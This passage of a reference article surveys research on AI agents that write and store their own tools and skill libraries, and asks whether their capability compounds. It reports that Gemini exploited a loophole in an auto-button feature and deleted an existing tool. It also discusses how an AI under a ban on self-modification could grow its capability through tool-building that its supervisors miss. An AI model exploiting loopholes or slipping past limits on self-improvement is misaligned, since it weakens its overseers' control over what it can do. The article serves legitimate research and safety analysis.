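# AI agents that build their own tools and skill libraries: what they show about how capability accumulates

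## What self-built tools are and how compounding would show

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task step by step. The model reads a web page or a folder of files, chooses an action, gets the result and chooses again. Some agents also save successful parts of their work as functions or written instructions, which they reuse when a similar task comes up. Researchers call each stored procedure a skill and the collection a skill library. Most of this research is very recent. *Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) surveys 124 papers on changing skill libraries and related subjects, 103 of them from the first five months of 2026.

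Skill libraries are meant to spare agents from solving the same problem repeatedly. In *SoK*, a review of the field, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a coding agent that has fixed the same kind of error a hundred times and still treats the next one as new, because whatever it worked out disappears with the context window (the text the model can take in at one time). A library would save the procedure. It is less clear whether the agent would improve once and stay there, or whether the skills it holds would make further skills easier to get.

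### The skill-building loop

An agent's base model is the trained language model, and its weights (the numbers that training sets) stay fixed while the agent works. The scaffold, which some authors call a harness, is the software around the model: prompts, tools, memory and the loop. The library is part of the scaffold. So if the agent does better on its hundredth task than on its first, and neither luck nor easier tasks explain the difference, the improvement must come from changes in the text and code that reach the model.

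Suppose someone asks an agent to add up a company's March invoices from a folder of spreadsheets. Some cells give the date as "4 March 2026" and others as "04/03/26", so the agent writes a short function, `read_date`, that converts them all to one standard form. Before the function enters the library, it must pass a check, called verification. The scaffold might run it on a sheet whose March total someone already knows. The total comes out wrong because the function read 04/03 as 3 April, so the agent corrects the code and runs it again. The scaffold then stores the function with a name and a one-line description.

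A week later someone asks which deliveries arrived late. The scaffold searches the library for entries that fit the request (this is retrieval) and offers `read_date` to the model, which calls it instead of writing a new date reader. The agent then builds on it by writing `days_late`, which calls `read_date` twice and subtracts one date from the other. The new tool goes through the same check and into the same library.

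Each step can fail without anyone noticing. If the stored description reads "dates in the March invoices", the search for deliveries may miss it, and the agent will write a second date reader. If the check is lax, a wrong function enters the library and spoils every later task that calls it. Li emphasizes this check most, because agents can easily produce plausible skills and a library improves only if something filters them. The filter may be a unit test, a trial run in the real environment or another model's judgement. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Agent Skill Induction, a system for web agents, checks whether the agent completed the task, whether it used the new skill, and whether the skill changed anything on the site before admitting it. Other systems keep checking after a skill is admitted. PSN, which Li describes, undoes a rewrite of its skills if success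 on three recent tasks drops by more than 20%.

### Code, written workflows and packages

`read_date` is executable code, and Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, also stores its skills as code. A machine can test code before anyone relies on it, and any base model that can call the same software can use the code.

A written workflow is a list of steps in plain language, such as "open the orders page, filter by month, export the table." Agent Workflow Memory, another web-agent system, mainly puts these workflows into the model's context, and the model still has to carry out every step. Written workflows are easy to transfer between models, but they are harder to verify because the only test is whether later tasks go better.

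A skill package combines the two. It is usually a folder with a file called SKILL.md, which gives a short description and then full instructions. The folder may also hold scripts. The agent reads only the descriptions at first and opens the rest when needed, so a large collection need not fill the context.

The form of a skill matters when researchers measure efficiency. As Zhang points out, one call to a program skill may contain several clicks and keystrokes. An agent with such skills can therefore record fewer steps while doing as much work as before.

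Researchers use the word "skill" loosely. Li finds six senses of it in the literature, one of which covers adapters, small sets of extra weights that alter the model itself. Adapters fall outside the question here, which is what accumulates while the model stays the same. Researchers also disagree about how to distinguish tools from skills. Jiang and colleagues use "tool" for a single fixed operation, such as a web search, and require a skill to have a condition for when it applies, a procedure, a rule for when to stop, and an interface through which other software can call it. For Li, the same Python function is a tool if somebody supplies it ready-made and a skill if the agent proposes, checks and revises it. In what follows, a tool is any code an agent can call and a skill is any stored, reusable procedure, so a self-built tool is a skill in the form of code.

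### Does keeping a tool count as self-improvement?

Self-built tools bear on an older argument in AI safety. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has described a "task-based" AGI as a generally capable AI that carries out bounded jobs for its users and doesn't pursue open-ended aims of its own. His example is an AI told to paint all cars pink and then stop. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, Yudkowsky (2016) writes that it "should not want to self-improve or control further resources beyond what is necessary" for the painting. It should also ask the user before developing any new technology the job needs.

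That exception for what is necessary leaves a lot to settle. The agent arguably needed `read_date` for the invoices, but it didn't need to keep the tool afterward. Anyone who adopts the rule has to decide whether writing a tool counts as self-improvement and, separately, whether storing it for next week does.

A stricter proposal has the same problem. *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent*, an entry in the online alignment research encyclopedia Arbital, describes a powerful AI that people build from algorithms they understand and that does not modify itself extensively. The entry also describes a loophole. Humans can't rewrite their own brains, but they changed how they do arithmetic by building calculators. An AI under such a ban might similarly change how it works by using whatever was available, and its supervisors might not catch every case.

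In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano says he sees no meaningful difference between self-modification and AI systems doing AI design, because people already do AI research with powerful software tools that will keep getting better. Someone replies on the same page that the difference is human understanding, since ordinary training changes a network but not so much that its builders lose track of what is going on. By that standard, a library of forty readable functions looks fairly harmless, but one with several thousand, many of them calling one another, might not.

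A limit may also be hard to enforce. Greater power to think and act helps with almost any goal, so designers would presumably have to block the pull towards it "all over the place", as Yudkowsky observes in *Limited AGI*. Tool-writing is a good example of such a pull because it comes up during ordinary work.

These essays predate agents built on language models, and none of them discusses skill libraries. How much harm a ban on stored tools would prevent, and how much benefit it would give up, depends partly on whether stored skills help an agent build more skills. If they do, a designer who allows a library could not know even roughly how capable the agent will be next month. The designer could still estimate this if the library gave the agent only a modest, one-time improvement.

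### Level gains, savings and compounding

A level gain is a one-time rise in performance that does not make later gains come faster. Say the agent got one in ten invoice tasks wrong because it misread dates. Adding `read_date` to the library removes those errors and raises success from 90% to 100%, but the tool brings no further gains.

A saved tool can reduce computation without enabling the agent to do anything new. For example, an agent that could already write a date reader uses less computation when it reuses a saved one. Such savings are easy to confuse with gains in ability because many experiments stop an agent after a fixed number of steps. An agent that needs fewer steps will finish more tasks before the cut-off, so its measured success rate rises.

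With compounding, the skills already in the library reduce the time or resources needed to acquire further useful skills. The economist Robin Hanson sketched a version of this idea before these agents existed, in *Fund UberTool?*, a 2008 essay that opens the collected debate of Hanson and Yudkowsky. In his terms, tool type A "aids" tool type B if people use A when they improve B, and these relations can form a circle. In this sense, `read_date` aids `days_late`. Compounding would need a great many such links, and the aided skills would have to help produce still more skills.

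A simple growth rule separates the cases:

dN/dt = cN^b

N is the number of useful skills the agent holds, t is the number of tasks it has attempted, and c sets the overall pace. Each time the library doubles, the rate at which new skills arrive is multiplied by 2^b. If b is 0, the size of the library makes no difference and growth is steady. If b is above 0, growth accelerates, and b = 1 makes it exponential. If b is below 0, each new skill makes the next one slower to arrive. This formula is a yardstick for comparing the studies in this reference, not a published law, and real libraries need not follow it.

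Take three agents that each gain 10 useful skills in their first 100 attempts.

| Attempts | Steady | Compounding | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 200 | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| 300 | 30 | 40 | 17.5 |
| 400 | 40 | 80 | 18.75 |

(Half a skill makes sense only as an average over many runs.) The steady agent adds 10 skills per hundred attempts, however many it already has. From the hundredth attempt on, the compounding agent doubles its library every hundred attempts, so b = 1. Both have 20 skills at 200 attempts, so a study that stopped there could not distinguish them. Weaker compounding is even harder to detect. An agent with b = 1/2 that also went from 10 skills to 20 would have about 33 at 300 attempts and 50 at 400.

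The levelling-off agent gains half as many skills in each round as in the one before and never passes 20. No constant negative b produces that pattern. With b fixed at −1, an agent that went from 10 skills to 15 would reach about 18.7 and then 21.8 in the next two rounds, and would keep growing slowly without limit. A ceiling requires b to keep falling as the library fills.

Few experiments run long enough for anyone to fit a curve like this, so it helps to know what else would point to compounding. There are four signs to look for:

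1. The agent reuses skills across tasks, that is, in tasks other than the ones it wrote them for.
2. It builds new skills out of old ones.
3. It acquires useful skills faster as the library grows.
4. Its advantage survives an equal-cost comparison, in which an agent with a library and an agent without one spend about the same computation.

Reuse is the easiest sign of compounding to record and to overrate. *SkillFlow* (2026), a benchmark for agents that build skills over a series of related tasks, counts a task as reuse if the agent reads or calls at least one stored skill. An agent can read a skill without benefiting from it, and Li notes that high use on this benchmark doesn't necessarily mean the skills are very useful.

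Building new skills from earlier ones is the most likely mechanism for compounding, but seeing an agent do this doesn't show how much it contributed to the agent's improvement. *SCAFFOLD* (2026) presents a web agent that composes skills from earlier ones. It kept improving through its fifth round, while agents with a flat list of skills stopped improving around the second. Each round also strengthened the agent's underlying policy through distillation, a form of training, so the gains can't all be attributed to the library.

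Faster acquisition is the only one of the four that measures b directly. It requires tasks of similar difficulty throughout, but task sequences often vary in difficulty. *ContinualSkillBench* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) arranges 100 tasks in each of five fields from easy to hard, which gives agents a fair chance to reuse what they learn. But if an agent collects fewer skills towards the end, the reason may be the harder tasks rather than the fuller library.

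Zhang separates two questions that studies tend to run together, which are whether to turn on a library given the extra computation it uses, and which agent to choose when total computation is capped. A library can be worth turning on when extra computation is allowed and still not be the best choice under a cap. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) found this with web agents, where a plain agent given a few more steps generally matched or beat agents with skill modules.

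### Why a count of stored skills does not measure capability

In the growth rule, N is the number of useful skills. A researcher can count the skills stored on disk, but that number can be very different from N.

Duplicates are one reason. SCAFFOLD reports that without the step that merges and prunes skills, the library grew to about 470 entries in five rounds. Most were near-copies, such as `login_v1`, `login_v2` and `login_with_email`. With the step on, the library settled near 181 entries, and the agent's success rate was 3.1 points higher.

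A weaker base model can also build a larger library. Guan and colleagues compared two models and found that GPT-4o, the weaker one, stored more skills than GPT-5.3-Codex and used them less often. They attribute this to GPT-4o saving each experience as a separate, narrow skill instead of merging related ones into general skills. The number of skills also depends on the tasks. The agent in *Memento-Skills* (2026) started with the same five skills on two sets of questions and ended with 41 on GAIA, a fairly small set of assistant-style problems, and 235 on Humanity's Last Exam, which spans eight academic fields. That difference is a poor reason to think the second run left the agent nearly six times as capable.

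Even when more skills help, success grows much more slowly than the library. In *WebXSkill* (2026), researchers extracted skills from recorded web tasks. Using all the recordings instead of a quarter of them increased the library from 105 skills to 591, but raised success on test tasks only from 62.8% to 69.5%. The researchers then kept all 591 skills and changed only how the agent searched for them. With a plain search of the whole list, success was 59.1%, lower than with 105 skills and a better search.

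A more accurate count would include only skills that the agent performs worse without. Researchers can test for that by removing a skill and running the tasks again. Zhang cites a study of Chameleon, a system that assembles tools into programs, in which researchers disabled selected modules and measured the effect on 500 examples. This method can overlook useful skills that overlap. If an agent has two login skills, removing one changes nothing because the other does the same job, though the agent may well need one of them. Chance can also make a useless skill look useful. In an example that Zhang works through, an agent succeeds at a task half the time with or without a certain skill. If a researcher runs the task three times with the skill and three times without it, the skill will come out ahead about 34% of the time.

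## Open-ended game runs: Voyager and its successors

Voyager, the Minecraft agent, is a natural place to look for compounding because it picks its own tasks in an open world, writes its own skills and keeps going for as long as the experimenters let it. Its creators, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), claimed in *VOYAGER* that building complex skills out of simpler ones "compounds VOYAGER's capabilities rapidly over time".

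Minecraft has no set goal. Players dig up materials and craft them into better tools, in an order known as the technology tree: they need a wooden pickaxe to mine stone, a stone one to mine iron, and an iron one to mine diamond. This order makes progress easy to measure, but progress alone doesn't show that a skill library helped, because each pickaxe makes the next one possible for any agent that keeps it. The question here is whether the stored code also helps.

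### How Voyager writes and keeps a skill

Voyager runs on GPT-4, with the cheaper GPT-3.5 for minor jobs. One instance of GPT-4 proposes the next task. Its prompt contains the overall aim, to discover as many different things as possible, and lists what the agent is carrying, what is nearby, and which tasks it has completed or failed. The prompt also includes an instruction to avoid tasks that are too hard for now, so an agent that starts in a desert might collect sand and cactus before it looks for iron.

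GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task, and Voyager runs it in the game. In one example from the paper, the first attempt to craft a stone shovel failed because the agent was two sticks short. GPT-4 revised the function to check for sticks and make more if necessary. Error messages from the code interpreter also help. When GPT-4 tried to craft an "acacia axe", the error showed that no such item exists, and GPT-4 switched to a wooden axe.

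Another instance of GPT-4 judges from the task and the agent's current state whether the agent has succeeded and, if not, suggests what to fix. After four rounds of code without success, Voyager drops the task and moves on to a different one. The judge receives only text, with no images of the game, so the prompt for proposing tasks rules out building and placing things.

If the judge approves a program, Voyager stores it. GPT-3.5 writes a short description of the program, and another model converts the description into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. For each new task, Voyager searches these embeddings and puts the five closest programs into GPT-4's prompt. Wang and colleagues checked 309 searches and found that the top five results included the right skill 96.5% of the time.

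Some of the stored programs call others, so Voyager did build some new skills out of old ones. For example, `craftWoodenPlanks` calls `mineWoodLog` if the agent has no logs, and `smeltFiveRawIron` calls `craftFurnace` if it has no furnace. The prompt also includes an instruction to keep functions generic, which GPT-4 didn't always follow, judging by the name `mineTenCobbledDeepslateBelowY0`.

### What the library added

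Voyager found an average of 63 different items in 160 prompting iterations, each of which is one round of writing or revising code. Wang and colleagues report that this was 3.3 times as many as its rivals found. The lead was consistent across runs, since the item lists in their appendix total 63, 58 and 67 for Voyager and 11, 22 and 25 for AutoGPT, the best of the rivals. But AutoGPT, a general program that splits a goal into subgoals, lacked Voyager's judge and task proposer as well as its library, and the researchers had to adapt it to Minecraft themselves. The 3.3 figure therefore reflects Voyager's whole design rather than the library alone.

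Removing only the library made a much smaller difference. The table gives the average number of iterations before the agent made its first tool at each level.

| Tool level | Full Voyager | Voyager without a library |
|---|---|---|
| Wood | 6 ± 2 (3 of 3 runs) | 7 ± 2 (3 of 3) |
| Stone | 11 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 9 ± 4 (3 of 3) |
| Iron | 21 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 29 ± 11 (3 of 3) |
| Diamond | 102 (1 of 3) | never (0 of 3) |

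The skill library made no clear difference for wooden and stone tools, as expected while it was still nearly empty. Iron tools came eight iterations sooner with the library, but the runs varied so much that this gap is only about as large as its standard error, if the ± figures are standard deviations. The diamond result is even weaker evidence, because only one of the six runs reached diamond tools. That run had the library, but there was a 50% chance of this even if the library had no effect.

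Wang and colleagues also removed or replaced other parts of Voyager and counted the items it found. Choosing the next task at random from a list of 101 items reduced the count by 93%, and removing the judge reduced it by 73%. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5. Wang and colleagues give no item count for Voyager without its library, and report only that this version tended to plateau in the later stages.

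The parts can't be cleanly ranked from these numbers. A random list can include a diamond before the agent owns a pickaxe, so it is a harsh test of how much a good task order matters. Removing the judge also removes the filter on what enters the library. Still, the library clearly didn't make up for a weaker model. The GPT-3.5 version kept the library, along with GPT-4 as judge and task proposer, but found less than a fifth as many items.

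### Moving the library to a new world

The finished library did better in a transfer test. Wang and colleagues put the agent in a new Minecraft world with an empty inventory, so it carried over only its code, and gave it four tasks it had not seen before. GPT-4 split each task into subgoals, and each attempt could last up to 50 iterations.

| Task | Voyager with library | Voyager without | AutoGPT with Voyager's library | AutoGPT alone |
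|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond pickaxe | 19 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 36 (2 of 3) | 39 (1 of 3) | 0 of 3 |
| Golden sword | 18 ± 7 (3 of 3) | 30 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | 0 of 3 |
| Lava bucket | 21 ± 5 (3 of 3) | 27 ± 9 (3 of 3) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Compass | 18 ± 2 (3 of 3) | 26 ± 3 (3 of 3) | 30 (2 of 3) | 0 of 3 |

The library cut Voyager's average iterations across the four tasks from about 30 to 19. It mostly made Voyager faster rather than more capable, since Voyager succeeded in 11 of its 12 attempts without it. AutoGPT went from no successes in 12 attempts to four when it used the library, whose skills it had not written. The library may have made AutoGPT more capable, or AutoGPT might have completed some of the tasks alone if it had been allowed more than 50 iterations.

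The same test casts some doubt on the diamond result. Voyager without a library made a diamond pickaxe in two of three attempts, though it had never made a diamond tool in 160 iterations of free exploration. It probably succeeded because it now had a named goal and a list of subgoals. If so, the earlier failures had less to do with missing skills than with what the agent chose to work on.

The researchers measured how quickly an agent finishes tasks with a completed library, not how quickly it adds to a growing one, so neither result shows compounding.

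### Steady growth in a helpful setting

The main evidence on speed is a graph of items found against iterations. Wang and colleagues say the full agent consistently makes new strides, while the version without a library tends to level off. In the growth rule given earlier, this would put b near 0 with the library and below 0 without it. Preventing a slowdown is useful, but they don't report any acceleration.

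The item count is also only a rough measure of useful skills. The 63 items from Voyager's first run include two kinds of planks and raw and cooked cod. Because GPT-4 chose tasks to suit what the agent could already do, it could keep raising the count by picking easy targets nearby.

Three runs are too few to tell a gentle curve from a straight line. The technology tree is fixed, and this experiment tracked only four levels of it, so even an agent that was speeding up would soon have run out of levels to reach. The experiment also measured effort in iterations, a practice later researchers have criticised, so a round with five long programs in the prompt counted the same as a round with none.

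Voyager also had a good deal of help. Wang and colleagues supplied ready-made functions such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem`, `smeltItem` and `killMob`, and the underlying software finds paths through the terrain. Many of Voyager's skills are therefore short programs that combine code other people wrote. The agent also came back to life nearby with its belongings if it died.

Then there is what GPT-4 knew before it started. Klein-Seetharaman, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Lomekwi*, point out that Voyager never had to discover, for example, that zombies drop rotten flesh. They designed a game in which such knowledge is no use. The agent has to open 9 to 11 locked doors, and random letters replace the names of all the objects. It can examine doors one after another, which turns up keys at random, or it can combine the right two kinds of shard into a machine that produces the key to any door. The researchers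 split the chance of success, S, into parts:

S = C × R × E + G

C is the chance that the agent gathers the right shards, R is the chance that it builds the machine once it has them, and E is the chance that it wins once it has built the machine. G is the chance that it wins without building the machine.

Larger models generally won more often, but they were less likely to build the machine when they had the parts. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, built it less often than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. This may partly reflect good judgement, since opening the doors by hand is sometimes quicker on average. The machine is also an object in a game, not code. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a more capable model will build more tools when free to choose. Voyager didn't have that choice, because its scaffold prompts the model to write a program for every task and stores each one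 that passes.

### Later Minecraft agents

A larger test with a newer model reproduced Voyager's diamond result. Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026), in *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, ran the published code six times with GPT-5-mini. Voyager reached iron tools in every run, after 34 ± 10 iterations, and diamond tools in two of the six. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, an open model that they describe as weaker, it reached diamond tools in one of six runs. They didn't test a version without a library, so the rerun doesn't show how much the library contributed.

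Their main purpose was to test their own rival system, PSN (Programmatic Skill Network), whose rule for undoing bad rewrites was described earlier. When a task fails, PSN traces the failure through the chain of skills and repairs the ones at fault. It also edits reliable skills less often and merges duplicates. With GPT-5-mini, PSN made diamond tools in all six runs, after 35 ± 16 iterations, and in one run it also collected obsidian, which is even harder to get. Without the repair step, it never reached diamond in three runs. Apparently the agent had to maintain its working programs as well as store them.

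Shi and colleagues counted how many other skills call each skill in the two libraries. In the runs with Qwen, almost none of Voyager's skills had any callers, while about 15% of PSN's had more than one. With GPT-5-mini, about 40% of PSN's skills had more than one caller, though that figure comes from a single run. These results weaken the claim that Voyager's skills build on each other but don't refute it, because Voyager's original runs used GPT-4, and a model can also copy from a program in its prompt without writing code that calls it.

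PSN achieved more than Voyager with a smaller library. Its library stopped growing and later shrank as it merged skills, while Voyager's kept growing. Voyager also got worse at tasks it had already mastered. Stored code doesn't degrade, so the larger library presumably made the right program harder to find or led the agent to write a worse one. Reorganising the library afterward only partly solved the problem. After Claude Opus 4.5 reorganised 58 Voyager skills into 65, the agent solved 69% of a fixed series of tasks that required combining skills, compared with 85% for PSN.

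PSN also comes closest to showing acceleration in Minecraft. On average, it took 12 iterations to get from stone to iron and only 13 to get from iron to diamond, a harder step. Compounding could produce this pattern, but so could working code of any origin, and nobody has measured how much harder each level is for an agent that already has the right pickaxe. Only one run reached obsidian, at iteration 77.

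An agent can also climb the tech tree without a growing library. Shi and colleagues ran ADAM, which has 47 skills written by people and works out what each one requires and produces, but writes no skill code itself. With GPT-5-mini, it reached diamond in all three runs, after 74 ± 23 iterations. Odyssey, another successor to Voyager, starts with 40 basic and 183 composite skills that its developers supplied. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review of agents that act in the physical world, notes that without this library a small model largely failed to produce code that would run.

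### Gemini and Pokémon

Pokémon games allow much longer runs. *Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Gemini Plays Pokémon, a livestreamed project, Google's Gemini models finished Pokémon Blue in May 2025, Yellow Legacy on hard mode in August and Crystal in November. The Blue run is weak evidence about self-built tools because people wrote the main helpers, including one for finding paths and one for boulder puzzles. In the project's question-and-answer page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), the developer also acknowledges interventions during that run and asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

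From the Yellow Legacy run onward, Gemini could write and run code, keep notes and define sub-agents, which are separate calls to the model with their own instructions. It built path-finders and battle advisers without being asked. It also found a loophole in a feature that presses buttons automatically, and used it to make a general tool for entering long button sequences.

Gemini revised its tools throughout the Yellow Legacy run, but most of the revisions were to a few navigation and battle components. During the final series of battles, the instructions for its battle adviser grew, shrank and grew again. Eventually a "master" agent took over and passed parts of each decision to five named checks. Gemini lost many times before beating the last opponent on its fourth try. It was building on its earlier work, but there was no comparison run without the tools, so nobody knows how much they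 helped. The choice of model mattered. On Crystal, with the same scaffold, Gemini 3 Pro reached similar early points in about half as many turns as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

A self-built tool can also hold an agent back. While trying to fly to the Power Plant, Gemini deleted an existing menu tool and wrote a new one, `fly_menu_navigator`. It then called the tool in the wrong format, so the scaffold ignored the call and pressed the "down" button instead. Gemini mistook this for the tool's output and repeated the same command 842 times. The episode lasted 1,003 turns, or about three and a half hours, and ended when Gemini had scrolled through every destination and noticed that the Power Plant wasn't one of them. Karten and colleagues found that Gemini wrote most of its tools in the first 50 to 200 turns after it met an obstacle, and stopped writing them once it had been stuck for more than 500 turns.

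Karten and colleagues then ran a controlled experiment on Pokémon Red and Emerald. The agent began with the screen, a text map of its surroundings and the buttons. At regular intervals, the same model reviewed the recent play and edited the agent's prompt, sub-agents, skills and notes, without restarting the game. The researchers compared this agent with a plain one that had none of these additions, and measured both the cost in dollars and the number of button presses.

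On Emerald, the self-editing agent with Gemini 3.1 Pro reached every milestone at a median cost of $130, about 40% less than the $215 the plain agent needed to reach 98% of them. With the smaller Flash model, the benefit was doubtful. The best self-editing version reached 80% of milestones for $42, while the plain agent reached 77% for $30. With Flash-Lite, the smallest model, the plain agent reached 20% and every self-editing version did worse, between 3% and 13%. Apparently, an agent must already be fairly capable before it benefits from making its own tools.

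The researchers credit the skill library with most of the improvement over the plain agent. They infer this from the length of the agent's routes and how often it called its skills, but they did not rerun the agent without the skills. Routes from its best navigation skills were at first nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible route, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there. This is a gain in the level of performance, and it is limited because routes can't get shorter than that minimum. The agent never used most of the skills it wrote, and a small set accounted for most of the calls.

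Karten and colleagues also started some runs with the skills, sub-agents and notes from an earlier successful run. On Emerald with Gemini 3.1 Pro, these runs reached 96% to 100% of the milestones for $110 to $140, about the same as runs that started from nothing. This suggests that the inherited materials did not make further progress much faster. The results on Red are unclear because the paper contradicts itself. According to the main text, agents that inherited these materials and kept editing them were more efficient at every milestone. But according to the appendix, they fell behind, eventually even behind the plain agent, after they replaced the inherited sub-agents with new ones that had not gone through the same repairs.

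## Making a tool once for many similar problems

In Minecraft and Pokémon, one challenge follows another, so it's hard to measure the value of any single tool. It's easier when the same kind of problem comes up hundreds of times and one function can handle them all. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this case in *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*. In their method, LATM, a strong, expensive model writes the tool and a cheaper model uses it.

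### How LATM makes a tool

In one test task, the model gets an unfinished string of brackets, such as `([]{<>`, and must supply the missing closing brackets in the right order, here `})`.

GPT-4, the tool maker, receives three solved examples and a request for a general Python function to solve problems of that type. For brackets it wrote `complete_sequence`, which reads the string from left to right, adding each opening bracket to the end of a list and removing the last entry when it reaches a matching closing bracket. The function then works backwards through the brackets left in the list and returns the partner of each. In the example, `(` and `{` are left, so it returns `})`. If the code fails to run, GPT-4 receives the error message and tries again, up to three times.

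GPT-4 then writes tests from three more solved examples. Each test turns a question in words into a call to the function and compares the result with the known answer. If a test fails, GPT-4 may correct the call but not the function, so this step can only reject a bad tool. Finally, GPT-4 packages the code with the calls from the tests as examples, and the package goes into the prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the tool user. For each new string, GPT-3.5 only has to copy the brackets into a call to the function, which Python then runs.

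Real requests arrive mixed together, so LATM can also use a third model, the dispatcher, which reads short descriptions of the existing tools and decides whether one fits the problem. If none does, a strong model or a person solves it, and the scaffold saves such cases until there are enough to make a new tool. As dispatcher, GPT-3.5 picked the right tool about 95% of the time and correctly judged whether a problem required a new tool about 96% of the time. But the six tasks were as different as sorting words and scheduling meetings, so it never had to choose between nearly identical tools.

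### What GPT-3.5 gained from GPT-4's tools

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 240 test problems for each task. When the models had no tool, they reasoned in text on the first four tasks. On the last two, they saw a few solved examples and answered without written reasoning.

| Task | GPT-3.5 alone | GPT-3.5 with tool | GPT-4 alone | GPT-4 with tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put five objects in order from clues | 66.4 | 79.7 | 88.8 | 86.6 |
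| Track objects through a series of swaps | 61.6 | 99.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Close brackets | 20.4 | 92.2 | 63.6 | 87.5 |
| Sort words | 59.2 | 98.3 | 90.9 | 99.1 |
| Find a number from its remainders | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Find a time for a meeting | 18.9 | 100.0 | 55.6 | 100.0 |

With the tools, GPT-3.5 beat unaided GPT-4 on four of the six tasks. On the bracket task, it beat GPT-4 even when both had the same tool, because GPT-4 sometimes closed a few brackets itself before passing the string to the function.

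The comparison overstates the tools' value, though, because the models without them couldn't run code. The word-sorting tool is a single call to Python's built-in sort. The remainder tool tries every number up to a limit, which in one example is 1,188,877. Any model that could write and run code could probably write either tool when it needed it. The table therefore combines the benefit of running code with the benefit of saving it for reuse, and most of the gain on these two tasks must come from running it.

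Cai and colleagues also tried passing GPT-4's written reasoning, instead of its code, to GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 then solved only 36.8% of the ordering problems and 63.2% of the swap problems. With written reasoning, GPT-3.5 still has to carry out every step itself, whereas a function carries out most of them.

Tool-making often failed. GPT-4 produced a function that passed its tests in 25 of 30 attempts, and the five failures were on the ordering, swap and meeting tasks. GPT-3.5 failed all 15 attempts at those three tasks, mainly because its functions worked only on the examples it had seen. It succeeded in all 15 attempts at the other three tasks. The models used error messages to correct their mistakes in only two of the 60 attempts.

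The model using the tool can also be too weak. Ada, the cheapest model in the comparison, solved 66% of the remainder problems with the tool GPT-4 made, but less than 10% of every other kind of problem. It had the same correct code as GPT-3.5 but couldn't reliably turn a question into a call to that code.

### When a tool pays for itself

Cai and colleagues express the savings as a formula and don't give measured totals. If one call to GPT-4 costs C and one to GPT-3.5 costs c, then n problems cost roughly nC with GPT-4 and nc + C with LATM. When they wrote the paper, C was more than 15 times c.

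A slightly more general version gives the point at which a tool starts to save money. Let M be the cost of making the tool, d the cost of solving one problem directly, and u the cost of solving one with the tool. Solving n problems directly costs nd, while the tool brings the total to M + nu. The two are equal when

n = M/(d − u)

Suppose making a tool costs 60 cents, solving a problem directly costs 3 cents, and solving it with the tool costs 0.5 cents. The tool saves 2.5 cents per problem, so it breaks even after 60/2.5 = 24 problems.

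| Problems | Total without tool | Total with tool | Average with tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $0.72 | $0.72 | 3 cents |
| 240 | $7.20 | $1.80 | 0.75 cents |
| 2,400 | $72.00 | $12.60 | 0.525 cents |

The average cost keeps falling because the agent spreads the one-time cost of making the tool over more problems, which accountants call amortisation. The savings don't compound, since every problem after the 24th saves the same 2.5 cents, and the average can never drop below half a cent.

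In LATM, each new kind of problem requires a new tool. The tool maker is given examples of the new task but not the tools it has already made, so a tenth tool should cost as much as the first if the tasks are equally hard. In the growth rule given earlier, b is 0. Compounding would require M to fall as the library grew, and nothing in LATM makes it fall. The experiments measure amortised cost and how well a cheaper model can use the tools a strong model makes.

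M should also include the cost of failed attempts. GPT-4 succeeded in three of five attempts at the meeting tool. At that rate, a working tool would cost an average of 100 cents at the invented prices, and the break-even point would rise from 24 problems to 40. The rule also applies only if answers with the tool are about as good as direct ones, since otherwise the tool saves money but lowers quality.

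*Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2026), a survey, argues that large families of problems easily pass the break-even point, and that tools become more worthwhile as models improve because solving each problem directly costs more. The invented prices partly support this. If a better model doubled both M and d, the break-even point would fall only from 24 problems to 22, but the saving on each later problem would rise from a constant 2.5 cents to a constant 5.5 cents.

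### CREATOR and CRAFT

CREATOR, which appeared at about the same time as LATM, also separates a general method from its use. The model first writes an abstract tool for the type of problem, then applies it to the numbers at hand. But CREATOR repeats both steps for every problem. Because it doesn't reuse the tool on later problems, any benefit has to come from a better answer to the current one.

CRAFT builds a specialised set of tools in advance and retrieves the relevant ones for each question, which makes it closer to a skill library. In *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents*, Tam, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran LATM and CRAFT with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on puzzles in arithmetic, algebra, algorithms, games and logic. On ten kinds of puzzle, the model got 55.7% right by reasoning in text, 58.3% with LATM and 76.5% with CRAFT. On another 13 kinds,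 it got 77.6% right with LATM and 74.1% with CRAFT. Reasoning in text took an average of 3,206 output tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), compared with 174 for LATM and 418 for CRAFT. As in the original LATM experiments, however, the model without tools could not run code.

Tam and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B to write better tools. This training changes the model's weights, but the resulting tools show how far code can transfer between models. A model with 350 million parameters solved 11.6% of puzzles across ten kinds without tools. It solved 23.4% with tools Qwen3-4B wrote before the training and 42.9% with tools it wrote afterward, about the same as with tools from a 30-billion-parameter model without this training.

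The small model's tools also helped a larger, 30-billion-parameter model, which averaged 76.6% across 25 tasks with them and 70.2% with tools it made itself. More than half of that gain came from puzzle types the small model had trained on, so it is weaker evidence about unfamiliar problems.

### Tool-making when models already write code

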